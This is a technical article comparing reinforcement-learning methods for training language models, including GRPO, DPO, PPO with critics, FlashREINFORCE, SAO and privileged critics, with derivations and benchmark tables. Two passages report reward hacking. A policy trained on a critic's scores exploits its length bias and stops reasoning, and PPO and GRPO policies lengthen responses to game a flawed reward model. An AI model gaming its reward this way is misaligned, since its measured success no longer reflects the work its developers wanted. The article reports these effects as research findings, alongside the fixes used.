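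Another test used only 30 competition problems for training. GRPO reached 95% on them but solved none of the next year's problems on a single attempt. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 2.5% on the next year's. Few developers would train on so little data, so ScaleRL, a later study that Hu and colleagues cite, is a better guide. In experiments that took 16,000 GPU-hours, it found batch-level normalization only slightly better than GRPO's.

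### DPO: no critic, no reward model, no sampling

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further and trains the policy directly on human comparisons. As noted earlier, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the reward must be

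$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. Putting this expression into that loss gives

$$L^{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

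At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so the loss is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that scores both responses equally. With β = 0.1, a 2-point lead for the preferred response requires a log-ratio difference of 20. Two 100-token responses reach this difference if each preferred token becomes 10% more likely and each rejected token 10% less likely.

DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. By the earlier estimate, two 7-billion-parameter models take 126 GB, half of what PPO's four models need. DPO also generates no text during training, which removes PPO's slowest step.

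The drawback is that the policy learns only from responses already in the dataset. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may never have been compared.

In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, DPO was 1 point behind PPO on summaries but beat it on conversations, by 10 points with Pythia and 30 with Llama. The Llama gap is mostly due to PPO's replies being only 17 tokens long. Comparing DPO with RLOO is a fairer test of whether sampling during training helps. With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat DPO by 11 points on summaries, 5 on conversations with Pythia and 2 with Llama. DPO's replies on the Llama model were the longest, at 104 tokens on average, which may have helped it with the judge. This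 comparison dates from early 2024 and doesn't show how DPO would do against a well-tuned PPO.

### How GRPO spread

DeepSeek was using GRPO well before it became popular. *DeepSeekMath* used it with 64 sampled responses per question to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports using GRPO for both DeepSeek-V3 and its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.

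DeepSeek-R1 brought GRPO wide attention in January 2025. A preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. DeepSeek released the R1 models publicly, so other groups had a striking result and a simple recipe to copy. R1-Zero showed that a model can learn long reasoning without a critic, but not that PPO would have done worse. In DeepSeek's own small test, PPO performed close to GRPO once λ was set to 1.

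Some of those who tried to reproduce R1 kept PPO. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO with λ = 1, while Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and Light-R1 used GRPO. The survey also cites Logic-RL, in whose tests PPO with the same λ was more accurate than GRPO. By mid-2026, Shen and colleagues had described GRPO as a turning point for training on reasoning, mainly because it needs less memory. But the reports of GRPO use cited here date from 2024 and 2025, and GLM-5.2's developers have since gone back to a critic.

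### What a group costs

GRPO saves memory but needs more responses per prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses to each question, so a batch of 512 responses covered only 32 questions. Late in training, each response could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

Hard prompts need the largest groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, groups of eight responses give an average update only 54% as large as very large groups would. Raising that figure to 95% takes groups of 69, compared with groups of 11 for a prompt the model solves half the time.

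Groups can also delay training, because GRPO can't compute any advantage until every response in the group has finished. If 5% of an agent's rollouts are very slow, 56% of groups of 16 will contain at least one. Some tasks, such as a live conversation with a user, can't be repeated to form a group at all.

Using a single advantage for the whole response matters more as responses get longer, because it doesn't separate the tokens that helped from those that didn't. *VinePPO* restores credit within a response without a trained critic, but only by sampling many more continuations. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that critic-free training is less crude than it looks. When software computes the gradient, signals from later tokens flow back to earlier ones through the model's attention layers. Under simplifying assumptions, these signals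 approximate how the expected reward changes with the model's internal state, which may help explain why a single advantage per response works at all. But the same signals flow back in PPO, so the argument doesn't rule out a benefit from adding a critic.

### FlashREINFORCE: neither critic nor group

In November 2026, a group at NVIDIA removed the group as well. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, sample one response per prompt and subtract the average reward of the batch:

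$$A_i = R_i - \bar R_{\text{batch}}.$$

A batch consists of whichever rollouts finish next, so none of them has to wait for others from the same prompt.

A batch average does not adjust for how hard each prompt is. To see whether that matters, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 128 rollouts per update, using either a batch average with one rollout for each of 128 prompts or a group average with four for each of 32. Everything else was the same. Over 30 evaluations on AIME problems, the batch average was ahead by 0.4 points. After update 3,000, the group average was ahead by 0.2. Scores typically changed by 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next, so neither lead means much.

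The training problems made this an easy test for the batch average, because the model could initially solve each of them between 20% and 80% of the time. If solve rates were spread evenly over that range, differences between prompts would account for only about 12% of the variation in rewards. A batch average could do much worse on data like the earlier example, where half the problems had a 95% solve rate, half had 5%, and differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation.

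FlashREINFORCE also averages the loss within each response, which means dividing by length, the step that Dr. GRPO removes. When Hu and colleagues gave every token equal weight instead, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens within about 150 updates, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 19% to 45%.

The two findings are compatible because the baselines differ. If failures tend to be longer than successes across a batch, weighting every token equally gives the failures more total influence, and the update mostly pushes probabilities down. Responses to the same prompt often have similar lengths, so a group average largely avoids this imbalance.

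Responses come from older versions of the policy, so the method also discards any response whose token probabilities have changed too much on average since generation. Discarding individual tokens by the same measure led to a collapse after about 1,200 updates.

FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% on three mathematics benchmarks after 800 updates with a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python, compared with 60.3% for GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with FlashREINFORCE completed 96.5% of ALFWorld household tasks that were not in the training data, compared with a published 76.8% for GRPO. These tests compare whole recipes, and the controlled test suggests that the baseline did not cause the difference in scores.

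FlashREINFORCE still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, even if the rollout contains many tool calls and only one was a mistake. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a learned value model could assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long task.

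## When is a critic worth its cost?

A critic is most useful when each policy update has few rollouts to learn from. With enough rollouts, averaging removes most of the noise that the critic would have reduced, but the critic still takes compute and may still add bias from bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task together, whereas earlier comparisons of PPO and GRPO typically used a single batch size.

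### More rollouts reduce noise but not bias

If a critic's errors push every gradient estimate in the same wrong direction, a larger batch doesn't average them out. Wei and colleagues therefore measure how closely the direction of an estimate matches that of the true policy gradient. They ignore the estimate's length because AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, takes steps of about the same size regardless of the gradient's length.

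The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimate $\hat g_B$ and the true gradient $g$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. A batch with $B = \nu$ reaches a cosine that is 71% of $c$.

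GRPO has an alignment of 1 when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. PPO's alignment is usually lower when it bootstraps from an imperfect critic, but its noise scale can be lower too. GRPO's noise scale was 4,032 in tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with episodes of 200 actions. The table uses that measurement alongside invented values for two critics, one used for heavy bootstrapping ($c = 0.8$, $\nu = 1{,}000$) and one for light bootstrapping ($c = 0.95$, $\nu = 2{,}000$).

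| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Setting the two methods' cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. If $q$ is the square of GRPO's alignment divided by PPO's, that batch size is

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - q\, \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{q - 1}.$$

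In this example, GRPO overtakes the critic at about 4,400 rollouts with heavy bootstrapping and at about 16,800 with light bootstrapping. Heavy bootstrapping gives the best estimates from small batches, but those estimates soon stop improving as the batch grows.

To check the formula, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million rollouts at each checkpoint. The formula's typical error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum, a simpler task in which the policy swings up a pole and balances it. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's after the early updates. PPO's noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce noise. When PPO has both lower alignment and a higher noise scale, GRPO is better at every batch size.

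Longer episodes make the gradient estimates noisier. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. The formula depends on noise only through $\nu/B$, so GRPO would need 28 times as many rollouts with the longer episodes to get equally close to the true gradient.

The training results followed this pattern. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. On HalfCheetah, with 200-action episodes, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead of GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. PPO with λ = 1 scored almost the same as lightly bootstrapped PPO throughout, so on these robots the critic was useful mainly as a baseline.

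### What happened with language models

The cosine measurements behind this account come from robots. Language model training weakens the link between gradient direction and progress, because it reuses rollouts from older policies and AdamW changes the direction of each step. Wei and colleagues therefore compared scores directly on two tasks.

The mathematics model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The terminal agent had 4 billion parameters and was trained on tasks in which it ran commands for up to 64 turns and used up to 65,536 tokens. Its reward depended on hidden tests of the computer's final state. PPO used length-adaptive GAE, where a larger α means less bootstrapping. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

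| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
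| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 rollouts per update and by 1.9 with 16. Few developers would use batches that small. With 256 rollouts, the lead shrank to 0.8 points. With 1,024 or more, GRPO tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO and beat the heavily bootstrapped version, which is consistent with the formula.

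The critic made more difference in terminal tasks, at batch sizes that developers use in practice. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 512 rollouts per update, but the methods tied at 2,048 rollouts.

The terminal results are less certain because each comes from a single training run. Repeated evaluations show how much a finished model's score varies, but not how much results vary between training runs. The critics also received the hidden grading tests and the hidden target state of the computer. In mathematics, the average benchmark score with a critic that received the reference answer and a solution was within 0.3 points of the score with an ordinary critic. Wei and colleagues report no such comparison for terminal tasks, where hidden tests might help a critic more.

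### Counting GPU-hours

Comparing methods at equal batch sizes favors PPO, because the comparison ignores the compute used to run and train the critic. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the critic took 189 of the 582 seconds in each step. Without it, the same hardware could run about 48% more steps in the same time.

Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time an efficient version of each run would need. On terminal tasks, PPO scored 33.8 with 128 rollouts per update and about 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. Generating text accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, so PPO saved far more GPU time by generating fewer rollouts than it used on the critic.

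The estimate for PPO leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, because all the PPO runs shared one pretrained critic. A developer who needed only one run would use about 141 GPU-hours including the pretraining, still less than half of GRPO's total. The estimates also leave out the processors that run the agents' commands, and counting those would favor the method with fewer rollouts.

At large budgets, the advantage shifts from PPO to GRPO. With 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched PPO on terminal tasks while using 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO reached the highest average of any run with 1,024 rollouts per update, and every run with larger batches used more compute.

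All the terminal runs made 200 updates, so a run with 128 rollouts per update used a quarter as many rollouts as one with 512. GRPO might also have reached the higher score with 800 updates of 128 rollouts each, perhaps in fewer than 342 GPU-hours, but this remains untested.

### One rollout per prompt

For some agent tasks, sampling a group of responses per prompt is a practical problem whatever the batch size. Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which Hou and colleagues developed for agents, samples one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. SAO has no other responses to the same prompt to average, so it relies on a critic for the baseline, and most of its design is meant to keep that critic accurate.

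SAO makes two critic updates for each policy update, so the critic can keep up as the policy changes. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different positions in the text. In early experiments, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from those layers. Freezing them assumes that the pretrained layers can already find the relevant text.

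The advantage calculation skips tool output. An agent's context alternates between tokens that it wrote and replies from tools, such as a program's error messages. The policy doesn't choose the tokens in those replies. Ordinary GAE would still compute a residual for each of them, and at λ = 0.95, a reply of 100 tokens would by itself cut the weight on everything after it to 0.6%. SAO instead connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

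$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s_{\text{next action}}) - V(s_{\text{last token}}).$$

If the critic predicts 0.5 just before the last token of a command and 0.2 after the tool's reply, that last token gets a residual of −0.3. The residual still includes any luck in the reply, because the second prediction takes the reply into account. The calculation does remove fluctuations in the critic's predictions within the reply, and it keeps a long reply from weakening the link between the command and later actions.

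Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO using the same two-sided masking. They used each method to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 128 rollouts per update. The model could run Python on the mathematics benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Verified, an agent must fix real bugs in open-source software.

| Benchmark | Before RL | GRPO, same masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
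| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 23.0 | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The two methods performed similarly for about 400 updates, after which SAO did better. Around the same time, the critic's explained variance rose clearly above that of a critic trained with one update per policy update, which is consistent with a better critic causing the improvement. The two methods used the same number of rollouts but not the same compute. By the earlier estimate, the critic's one prediction pass and two updates take about 14 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for the policy's update, though freezing the attention layers reduces the critic's total somewhat.

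Removing or replacing parts of the method gave these results:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| *VAPO*, without the two-sided mask | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of the last 8 rewards for each prompt, no critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

With only one critic update, SAO scored slightly below GRPO on BeyondAIME, so its advantage depends on how well the critic is trained. Freezing attention had a large effect on AIME 2025 and almost none on BeyondAIME. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

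The running average did especially badly, barely improving on the model before reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that it averages the last eight rewards for a prompt, which come from older, weaker versions of the policy. Treating each of the agent's turns as a single action, with one critic prediction per turn, also worked less well than predicting at every token. After 400 updates, the best turn-level version scored 87.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8 for the token-level version.

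Z.ai used SAO to train agent skills in GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for each token. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, earlier GLM models had used GRPO. GLM-5.2's attempts at tasks ran so long that the team split them into pieces, which made it hard to average over a group. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques used for the next model, GLM-5.3. These models show that critic-based training can work at a very large scale, but the controlled comparison with GRPO used only the 30-billion-parameter model.

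### Critics that see the answer

A critic can use information that the policy never receives, because developers discard the critic after training. Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI call such a critic a privileged value function. It might receive the correct answer to a mathematics problem, a solved Sudoku grid, or the other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards.

The earlier proof for baselines still works if the extra information is independent of the current token, given the text so far, because the policy's token probabilities then don't depend on the critic's extra input. A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the policy started writing, and other responses meet it because the policy sampled them separately. The result of running the agent's own finished program does not, because it depends on the tokens the critic is evaluating. A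 critic that received this result could predict the reward almost perfectly, and the tokens that made the program work would get almost no credit. The proof covers a critic used as a baseline, with λ = 1. If training also bootstraps, errors in a critic with extra information can bias the gradient, as they can with any other critic.

As Qi and colleagues point out, an ideal critic wouldn't need to be given the answer when the prompt determines it. But an ordinary critic may have to solve much of a Sudoku before it can tell whether a half-filled grid can still lead to the solution. If it is given the solved grid, it only has to compare the two.

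Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with a group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic, all at λ = 1. The tasks were Sudoku played one cell per turn, predicting what programs do (CodeIO), and a mixture of short reasoning puzzles. The privileged critic led to the highest training reward in every setting. Its advantage was largest on Sudoku, where it also improved explained variance the most. On CodeIO, the privileged critic still beat the group average, even though it received only the other three responses in the group and their rewards, without a reference answer.

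The ordinary critic beat the group average on the reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on CodeIO and clearly worse on Sudoku. All these critics started with a random output layer and had only 20 updates before the policy began to change, so longer pretraining might have helped. The results are averages over only two or three runs, and they measure reward during training instead of accuracy on a separate test.

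Extra information improves a critic's predictions more reliably than it improves the policy. In the mathematics check by Wei and colleagues, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variation in reward just before the last token, compared with 53% for the ordinary critic, yet the policies' accuracy was about the same. Much of the privileged critic's advantage came at the end of the response, and the two critics performed nearly identically near the start, before the answer had taken shape.

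Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning and raised accuracy on AIME 2025 when they trained on about 40,300 mathematics problems. Giving it official solutions also helped modestly, although only 7,300 of the problems had one. In the small test with 1,460 problems, the reference answer again sped up training, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined. A better critic can therefore make a policy overfit its training problems sooner.

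### Mixing the critic with the group average

A critic is often least accurate early in training, when it has seen little data, whereas a group average works from the first batch. TETHER, also from Venkatraman and colleagues, combines the two:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{group}} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t}).$$

Here $b_i^{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, which gives RLOO's baseline, and can rise to 1, which leaves only the critic.

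Suppose a successful response belongs to a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The other three responses average 0.33. The critic predicts 0.3 before an important step and 0.9 after it. The group average alone gives tokens at both points an advantage of 0.67, while the critic alone gives 0.7 and 0.1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the advantages are 0.68 and 0.38. TETHER keeps some of the critic's distinction between the two points but relies less on the critic.

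After each batch, the software finds the $\rho$ that would have best predicted the observed rewards:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b^{\text{group}})(V - b^{\text{group}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(V - b^{\text{group}})^2\big]}.$$

If the critic and the group average have independent errors of equal size, $\rho$ is 0.5, and the mixture has half the error variance of either one. The software smooths $\rho$ over many batches. It uses the new value only on the next batch, because otherwise a response's own reward would influence its baseline and could bias the gradient.

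TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in its test, the three above and formal mathematical proofs. It beat the group average on the reasoning puzzles and the proofs and matched it on CodeIO, but still did worse on Sudoku.

Oddly, $\rho$ settled at its highest level on Sudoku, where using the critic alone had given the worst results. The critic was predicting rewards comparatively well by then, but Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic early in training had slowed the policy, which never caught up. That would explain why the critic alone did so badly and why starting from the group average recovered part of the lost performance.

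These experiments compared methods at equal numbers of rollouts, but not on equal hardware. The group average used two to four machines with eight GPUs each, depending on the task. The versions with a critic used two more machines, one to train the critic and one to make predictions, which increased the number of GPUs by 50% to 100%. The results therefore show that better critics can learn more from the same rollouts, but not that they need less compute overall.

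Lowering λ slightly, from 1 to about 0.99989, also clearly improved the results of both critics on the reasoning puzzles. In a response of 8,192 tokens, the final reward then keeps about 40% of its weight at the first token, the same as in length-adaptive GAE with α of about 1.1. Some comparisons that found λ = 1 best included only much lower alternatives, such as 0.95, so they could have missed this range.

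### Smaller critics and second uses

Using a smaller critic reduces memory and compute more directly. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could help train a policy with 8 billion, though it was less effective than a full-size critic. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters also worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for one with 14 billion.

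Two small critics did better when they learned from different data. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same responses make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them gains little. Liu and colleagues gave each critic a different half of the responses to every prompt. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. Using more than two critics helped little, but using larger ones kept improving the results.

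At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 14-billion-parameter critic takes 224 GB, while training two 1.7-billion-parameter critics takes 54 GB in total. Replacing the large critic with the two small ones cut peak memory by only about 20%, because peak memory also includes the policy and intermediate results. It also made each step about 20 seconds faster. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the full method scored about 3 points higher than GRPO on average across four mathematics benchmarks.

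That lead comes only partly from the critics' predictions. The full method also skips the policy update on the 20% of tokens where the two critics agree most, on the theory that little is left to learn there. In one test that used each batch four times, this change alone added about 6 points. The method also removes the entropy bonus where the critics disagree most. Dai and colleagues treated disagreement between a critic's heads as a reason to explore, whereas Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign that the token has little to do with the outcome. Both methods improved on ordinary PPO, so how to interpret critic disagreement remains unsettled.

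A trained critic can also be reused, so the compute spent on it serves more than one training run. *Unlocking the Critic* froze a critic after 800 steps of ordinary PPO and used its final predictions as the reward in further training, without checking any answers. The critic can score unfinished text, so training didn't have to wait for every response to end, and about half were cut off at a limit of 4,096 tokens. The resulting policy scored higher in validation than one trained by PPO under the same limit, and its training took 19% fewer GPU-hours. But the critic first had to learn from about 560,000 checked responses.

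This critic could distinguish good attempts at a problem from bad ones, which many critics can't. After 256 tokens, its scores mainly reflected how hard the problem was, and it did little better than chance at ranking a successful attempt above a failed one at the same problem. After 4,096 tokens, it ranked the successful attempt higher 84% of the time.

Using the critic as a reward also gives the policy new errors to exploit. This critic scored longer responses lower even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on its raw scores stopped reasoning. Correcting for length and converting the score to pass or fail prevented this.

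### Chat and preference rewards

Most of these results come from tasks where a program can check the outcome, while RLHF usually trains on a learned reward for conversation. Chat responses are often short and take little compute to sample, so a critic should help less if Wei and colleagues' account is right. RLOO did beat PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' early tests on summaries and conversations, but PPO's settings were poor.

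In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result in favor of a critic. They trained models for practical, multi-turn conversations with a learned reward model that often made mistakes, then had GPT-4o converse with the models and judge them. Ordinary PPO and GRPO both collapsed, with final average scores of 40.1% and 36.2%. Their responses grew much longer, and the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. PPO with a modified critic finished at 83.8%, and its responses hardly changed in length.

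The modified critic has a narrow internal layer that makes it discard details that don't help predict reward. It also has to keep predicting words, which is meant to keep its reward predictions based on the meaning of the text. Zhu and colleagues argue that such a critic filters out errors in the reward. A critic used only as a baseline can't do this, because a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. With bootstrapping, a critic that doesn't predict the reward for length could pass less of it on to the policy, so the critic's bias would help by counteracting the reward model's. Ordinary PPO collapsed even though it has a critic, so having one was not enough by itself.

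*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests PPO more broadly, on general chat tasks, but compares it with DPO rather than with a critic-free method that samples responses. DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of tasks from 54.1 to 60.3. The best of 17 PPO runs, each with a different reward model, scored higher, though choosing the best of 17 gives PPO an advantage. Performance also dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts, so a poor match between the two could easily outweigh any benefit from the critic.

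Qi and colleagues compared a critic with a group average on open-ended prompts, using a language model as the judge. The group average eventually matched the critic. Giving the critic the judge's criteria improved its predictions but did not improve the policy.

A critic may be more useful when preferences change during training. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which a judge rewarded good responses in one style, then switched to a second style and later a third. They compared SAO with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, using one response per prompt for both. SAO recovered faster after each switch and reached higher rewards. They left out group-based methods because a real user usually reacts to only one response. They caution that their results may not carry over to RLHF outside agent tasks, or to settings with shorter rollouts.
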